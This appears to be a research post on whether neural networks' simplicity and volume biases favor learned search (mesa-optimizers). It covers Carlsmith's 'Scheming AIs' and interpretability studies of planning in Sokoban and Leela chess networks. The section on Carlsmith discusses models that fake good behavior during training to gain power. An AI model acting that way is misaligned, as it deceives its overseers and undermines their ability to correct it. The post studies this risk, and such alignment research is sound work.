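*Neural Redshift* proposed that a network generalizes best when the complexity it is biased toward matches the target's. One participant in an online discussion took this as evidence against mesa-optimizers. They argued that training would favor a mesa-optimizer only if its complexity were similar to that of the training data, which they thought unlikely unless the data described an optimizer.

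Another participant replied that the architecture only has to prefer simpler fits to more complex ones. If no function of complexity 1 fits the data, training finds one of complexity 2, and so on. Many mesa-optimizers probably have much shorter descriptions than the training data does, so a preference for simplicity would, if anything, favor them.

The two participants were using different notions of complexity. Teney and colleagues mainly measured how much a network's output varies from one input to another, while the reply concerns description length. These measures can disagree in a maze, where closing a single passage can reverse the best first move. A short search routine can compute the best first move for any maze, but that function may have little volume in a network biased toward smooth functions. The same bias would apply equally to heuristics or a table that gave the same answers,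 so *Neural Redshift* does not show which mechanism has more volume.

### Counting parameters instead of lines of code

Carlsmith separates several meanings of "simplicity" in the report *Scheming AIs*, which asks whether models might fake good behavior during training to gain power. "Re-writing simplicity" is how short the network's algorithm would be in a programming language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is how few weights the network uses to implement it. The ten-step search in the example above has the same short program in both networks, but the layered network needs ten times as many bits for its weights. Carlsmith often focuses on parameter simplicity because it does not depend on the choice of programming language.

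Carlsmith also warns against using "simple" to mean "probable in advance". If "simple" just meant "having a large volume", the claim that volume favors simple mechanisms would be true by definition and have no bearing on search.

Carlsmith thinks the most compelling reason to expect a preference for simplicity is that an algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more free for other purposes that increase reward. This reason does not apply to a network that already fits all its training data with weights to spare. Carlsmith mentions Mingard's evidence about P(f) as a possible further reason but has not examined it in depth.

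Even if training favors simplicity, Carlsmith expects a simpler goal to save only a tiny fraction of a model's weights. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to specify any of them. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight model.

This is a good argument if the weights are valuable because the model could use them for something else. It is weaker if volume matters, because saving 50 bits multiplies the volume by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, regardless of network size. But a difference of a few hundred bits elsewhere in the mechanism would outweigh this advantage, and we have no reliable way to estimate such differences. Carlsmith's calculation also compares models that already pursue goals, so it doesn't show whether volume favors search over heuristics.

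### Planning in a Sokoban network

Some trained networks learn something like search. The most detailed evidence comes from networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets inside a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The network comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which tested whether a flexible architecture would learn to plan without a built-in planning algorithm. It has three convolutional layers with memory and runs them three times before each move. Reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to earn more reward.

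Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network for 250 million moves. They predicted how the player would move and where it would push the boxes using linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity. The probes showed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. These routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

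They then altered the network's activity to make it take a longer route than usual. For the player's own route, this worked in 90.1% to 98.8% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 27.8% to 33.7% for random alterations of similar size. For a box's route, it worked in 56.2% to 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% for random alterations. The plans therefore influence what the network does.

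Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, were more cautious, concluding with low confidence that their network does not search by comparing several plans. The network had 1.29 million weights and was trained on 900,000 levels. A probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, and changing the plan changed the network's actions. But the group could not find a value that the network assigned to each plan, and the number of thinking steps a level required did not track the number of positions that A* had to examine.

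*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same network, identified 59 "path channels", parts of the network's memory where activity at a square means that the player or a box will later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

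The weights between path channels extend routes one square at a time. A wall produces negative activity that spreads back along a route and cancels it, so an alternative can develop. When routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The group found the same mechanisms in four other training runs. They conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and compare the activity in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how good an action is.

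This is good evidence for search in the sense of generating alternatives and selecting one. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. The training reward penalizes every step, but the path channels do not represent route length. The network usually takes shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

Weight decay was not an important cause, because the layers that do the planning were trained without it. In the 2024 training run, which produced the network for both papers, penalties applied only to the action scores and the weights of the output heads. The penalty on the weights had a coefficient of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and Taufeeque and colleagues believe these penalties had essentially no effect. Bush and colleagues also penalized only the action scores and output heads.

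### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a network with an explicit search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the network without the search and found that it represents later moves in a winning line and uses them to choose its first move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How it looks ahead varies greatly from position to position.

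The network is a 15-layer transformer, so look-ahead can develop in a network without repeated layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that look-ahead coexists with heuristics. They worked out which move the network would output if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 chess puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different one.

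Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues cut the single connection that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network together. But the last layers increasingly favored safe moves, while most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the group altered the network's activity so that the opponent's threats influenced it less, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

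This network both searches and uses heuristics, and which one determines its move depends on the position. It therefore does not clearly belong to either side if weight space is divided into networks that search and networks that use heuristics. The group analyzed trained networks and did not test whether weight decay affects the balance between search and heuristics.

### Why finding search does not show that volume caused it

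The Sokoban experiments show that a network can learn to plan without weight decay, but a shortage of parameters may have contributed. A typical training level takes about 30 moves, so the 900,000 levels involve roughly 27 million moves, or 54 million bits at 2 bits per move. Even at 32 bits per weight, the network's 1.29 million weights hold only 41 million bits. The network therefore could not store all the solutions in a plain table, although it might have had room for a compressed table or a large set of heuristics.

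The architecture also lets the network implement search with unusually few distinct weights. The network uses the same weights at every square and repeats its layers, so it only has to learn once how to extend a route, as in the reused-weights column of the example. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet that shares weights between squares but does not repeat its layers. It too had a plan that influenced its moves, so a network can learn some kind of plan without repeated layers. However, it solved only 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the recurrent network. This comparison does not measure volume, and the two networks also differ in size and other respects.

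Reward alone may explain the planning. If heuristics cannot solve enough levels, reinforcement learning will favor planning even if the weight settings that plan are rare. The volume argument is about which mechanism is more common among networks that perform equally well, and none of these studies sampled such networks at random. In chess, the network learns to predict which moves Leela's search program will examine most often. It may develop look-ahead because this helps it imitate that program.

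A direct test would use mazes small enough for researchers to find random networks that fit the training set. They would compare two architectures, one that repeats a single layer and one that has separate weights in each layer, using the same training set, the same range of weights and no weight decay for both. They would then measure how often the random networks of each type search. If search is common in the first type and rare in the second, volume favors search only when the architecture can reuse weights. If search is rare in both, planning in trained networks must have another cause.
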